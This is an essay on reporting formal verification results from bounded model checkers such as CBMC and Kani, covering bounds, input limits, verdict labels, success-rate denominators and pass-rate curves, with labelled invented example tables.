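| Code | `copy8.c`, with a hash of the file |
| Verdict | Input-bounded proof |
| Sentence | For every `n` from 0 to 4, no execution of `copy8` violates the listed properties. |
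| Tool | CBMC 6.8.0, default solver |
| Command | `cbmc copy8.c harness.c --function harness --unwindset copy8.0:5 --unwinding-assertions` |
| Properties | CBMC 6 default checks, with the full list attached; no assertion about the copied bytes |
| Bound for each loop | `copy8.0`: 5 tests of the condition, or 4 iterations |
| Unwinding assertions | On, and all hold |
| Input limits | `n <= 4`; `src` is not null and has at least `n` readable bytes |
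| Limits in the specification | None; the function accepts any `size_t` |
| Replaced functions | None |
| Changes to the code | None |
| Resource limits | 60 seconds and 6 GB; finished in 0.1 seconds |

Everything in the entry is true, even though this function has a buffer overflow. A reader who compares the two rows on limits can see that the run left out almost every length the function accepts, which they couldn't have seen if the entry had just said "verified".

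The tool's version matters because it can change which properties the checker tests. Kolyakov and colleagues found that FreeRTOS lacks some of CBMC's newer default checks because it still uses version 5.95.1. The version can also determine whether a proof covers termination. Cook and colleagues write that Kani does not support decreases clauses, so none of their loop-contract proofs show that a loop ends. Kani's current documentation does describe these clauses.

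The full command matters because some options can change the verdict. The CProver manual lists `--full-slice`, which removes code CBMC considers irrelevant, among the options users have reported as unsound. Graders should also keep any warnings CBMC prints.

If a system adjusts its own settings, the report should give the settings from the run that produced the verdict. For example, when CBMC returns an error, BMC-Agent tries again with a different configuration and may replace a called function that it included in full the first time.

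The report should give the cause when a run ends without a verdict. Kolyakov and colleagues, for example, separate the 25 artifacts that ran out of time from the 29 that ran out of memory. Another artifact needed a solver that the researchers had not installed, so its missing verdict doesn't indicate how hard the code is to check.

### One hundred programs, five headline rates

Suppose a grader checks 100 programs with unwinding assertions on. In 30 of them, only an unwinding assertion fails, so the grader runs those again with the assertions off. This time 22 pass and 8 time out, so for those 8 the unwinding failure stands. The final results are:

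| Verdict | Programs |
|---|---|
| Unbounded proof | 12 |
| Input-bounded proof | 31 |
| Truncated pass | 22 |
| Violation | 15 |
| Unwinding failure | 8 |
| Unknown | 12 |

The grader could report any of these figures as the success rate:

| What counts as success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded proofs | All programs | 12% |
| Unbounded and input-bounded proofs | All programs | 43% |
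| All passes | All programs | 65% |
| All passes | Passes and violations | 81% |
| No violation found | All programs | 85% |

Every rate is arithmetically correct, but the highest is seven times the lowest. The first table is short enough to print in full. A grader with room for only one sentence could write, "We proved 12 of 100 programs free of the listed errors for all inputs, proved 31 more for inputs up to the stated sizes, and found errors in 15." The reader can work out from this that 42 programs remain undecided.

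The same choice of denominator arises in real campaigns. Kani verified 11,970 functions in the Rust standard library, which is 71% of the functions for which Autoharness produced a harness, but 35% of all 33,955. Cook and colleagues warn that these results do not all carry the same weight, and break them down by type of function and by whether the function has a contract.

### Labels in use

Existing labels each record part of what a reader needs.

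| Source | Label | Fuller wording |
|---|---|---|
| FormAI, 2023 | NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k | No violation found before a loop exceeds a bound of 1; unwinding assertions off |
| Viverra | FACT [k=5] | Holds in a reduced program whose loops run at most five times; not checked in this program |
| BMC-Agent | Verified clean | No violation of the selected checks within the listed bounds, if callers meet the inferred precondition |
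| Autoharness, no contract | Verified | No violation of Kani's checks for any value that the input types allow |

The first FormAI label mentions a bound, but the rows of data don't repeat the warnings that *The FormAI Dataset* gives about it. For the second collection, Tihanyi and colleagues published the full ESBMC command and separated successes, violations, unknowns and errors. They define an unknown as a run that found no counterexample in the time allowed, and add that a longer run might find one.

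Viverra puts the bound next to each claim, where a reader is most likely to see it. But the bound k = 5 describes the reduced program, and a limit such as "lists of up to five integers" would be more informative to the user.

Viverra's conditional label, `FACT[k=K, cond]`, marks a statement that passed only when the checkers assumed earlier assertions. Wu and colleagues trace these assumptions back, drop those that the checkers proved outright, and replace conditional ones with their own conditions, so the only conditions left are assertions that failed or timed out. If one of them failed because of a real bug, the labeled statement may be false in exactly the executions that trigger the bug. The label should therefore show whether each condition failed or timed out.

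Viverra also leaves out the assertions it could not verify. In the program for addition in a given base, a user would see comments for 9 assertions but nothing about the 14 that failed. A line such as "9 of 23 assertions verified" would fix this.

The precondition is the important detail to report for BMC-Agent, because the system may tighten it after a counterexample. Sun and colleagues point out that a counterexample's disappearance proves nothing by itself. The new clause may state something that callers already guarantee, or it may exclude inputs that they can supply. BMC-Agent tests each clause against visible callers but not external ones, and it rejected 95 proposed clauses in 611 rounds of refinement on VibeOS. A report should therefore print the final precondition and mark any clause the system added to remove a counterexample.

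### Rules that require unbounded proofs

A project can also decide in advance which kind of result it will accept. The Rust standard library campaign does this in its rulebook, *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, which divides the work into challenges, each with its own success criteria.

| Code to verify | Required scope |
|---|---|
| Nodes of `BTreeMap` | Unbounded for functions with loops or recursion |
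| `LinkedList` | Lists of arbitrary shape; simple element types are enough |
| Sorting of short slices | Every valid length |
| `String` | Any length for 9 of the 15 listed functions |
| Slices, iterators and `RawVec` | Any length and any element type |
| `CStr`, a type for C strings | Bounded harnesses are acceptable |

Such a rule can differ by function. The `String` challenge requires an unbounded proof for `retain`, which goes through the whole string, but not for `pop`, which removes one character. It therefore doesn't require a loop invariant where there may be no loop that depends on the string's length.

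The rules also show that a report needs to say what a proof is unbounded in. A proof about `LinkedList` can cover lists of every length but only integer elements, whereas the slice challenges require a proof for every element type. Under the table of verdicts above, the sentence reporting an integer-only proof would need to state that limit.

An acceptance rule must also cover assumptions, or a contributor could meet it by restricting the inputs. The rulebook requires at least two committee members to approve each contribution, and it includes a warning to reviewers about conditions that over-constrain input values. In one challenge, on functions that handle raw pointers, contributors are asked for something close to the checklist above: the assumptions behind each proof, the properties it guarantees and how others can audit it.

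Some benchmarks accept only unbounded proofs because of the languages they use. Wu and colleagues cite one from 2025 by Bursuc and colleagues. It tests "vericoding", which means generating code with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and its tasks are in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Verifiers for these languages reason about loops through invariants and about recursion through induction, so a pass has no unwinding bound to report. The grader still has to reject solutions that use shortcuts such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof.

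Pass and failure rates from a vericoding benchmark don't belong in the same columns as those from CBMC. When a model fails a vericoding task, its code may be correct and lack only a proof. That result is closer to an unknown than to a violation, which comes with an input that breaks the program. A model could therefore score much lower in Dafny than in C without writing worse code.

### Will the labels work?

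Longer labels help only if people read them. Wu and colleagues worry that partial specifications may mislead users into thinking the whole program is correct, and suggest that interfaces should make the scope of each guarantee clear. We can't tell from their user study whether a tag such as `[k=5]` is enough, because by their description the comments in the study began with `//FACT:` and were meant to preserve only the logic of the assertion. It would be easy to test this directly by showing groups of people the `copy8` result, each with a different label, and asking whether the function is safe when `n` is 9.

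Until someone runs that test, it seems safer to put the limit inside the claim than in brackets after it. "No overflow for `n` up to 4" is harder to shorten by accident than "No overflow [k=5]". Storing the type of verdict in its own field would also help, since people would then have to combine proofs with truncated passes deliberately.

An unbounded proof of a weak property may be less useful than a bounded proof of a strong one. For a sorting function, compare "never reads outside the array, for any length" with "returns a sorted array, for up to ten elements". Neither implies the other. A function that returns its input unchanged satisfies the first, while a function that sorts short arrays correctly and crashes on long ones satisfies the second. Whether a proof is bounded doesn't determine which result is more useful, so the report should list each property with its own verdict instead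 of giving the program a single grade.

A weak property can also be a mistake. In s2n-tls, an encryption library, one harness was meant to check that a 16-bit number matched its two bytes:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the assertion holds whenever `hi` is not zero, whatever `*dest` contains. Kolyakov and colleagues found 21 harnesses in four projects with this error or one of two others, and all 21 passed. An unbounded proof of such an assertion would be no more useful than a bounded one. This is a good reason to print the property itself in the report, not only its name.

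The scale doesn't penalize programs whose inputs are naturally small. If an input-bounded proof covers every input in the specification, it is unbounded, and the report can call it that. The limit has to come from the specification, the input type or a check in the code, not just from the harness, and the entry should include its source.

### Pass rate as a function of k

A grader could check every program at several bounds rather than one and plot the results. A pass rate that includes truncated passes is a poor measure to plot, because it can fall due to either new violations or new timeouts, as in the FormAI-v2 trial runs.

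It is better to plot two shares and keep the results from earlier runs. Let V(k) be the share of programs with a violation at any tested bound up to k. Let C(k) be the share with a proof at any tested bound up to k, meaning that every check passed and every unwinding assertion held. Neither share can fall as k rises, because a larger bound can't remove a violation or undo a proof. The true share of faulty programs, for the inputs that the harnesses allow, then lies in this range:

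V(k) ≤ true share ≤ 1 − C(k)

The gap between the two limits is the share of undecided programs.

Here are invented results for two models that each wrote 100 programs for the same tasks:

| k | A: violations | A: proofs | A: possible range | B: violations | B: proofs | B: possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10–80 | 18 | 50 | 18–50 |
| 10 | 22 | 45 | 22–55 | 20 | 70 | 20–30 |
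| 50 | 31 | 52 | 31–48 | 20 | 74 | 20–26 |

At k = 2, model A has fewer violations than model B, but 70 of A's programs are undecided, and many of them fail in later iterations. The ranges overlap at k = 2 and k = 10, so those runs don't show which model is better. At k = 50 the ranges no longer overlap, since at least 31 of A's programs are faulty, compared with at most 26 of B's. B therefore did better on these 200 programs within these input limits. This doesn't show that B would do better on other tasks, because with 100 programs a share near 25% typically varies by about four percentage points from sample to sample.

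Two curves are comparable only if the grader used the same tasks, properties, input limits, tool version, computer and time limit for both models. If the models' functions take different inputs, the grader has to write harnesses that allow equivalent inputs. Even then, the same k can cover different amounts of work. If one program handles one list element per iteration and another handles two, the second can finish a list twice as long within the same bound.

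For this reason, a curve of the results against the input limit N is often easier to interpret. At each N, the grader raises the unwinding bounds until every unwinding assertion holds or time runs out. A proof for inputs of up to 20 elements also covers inputs of up to 10, so as N rises, the share of programs with a proof can only fall and the share with a violation can only rise. A reader can then look up the input size needed for a particular use and see what share of programs have a proof that covers it.
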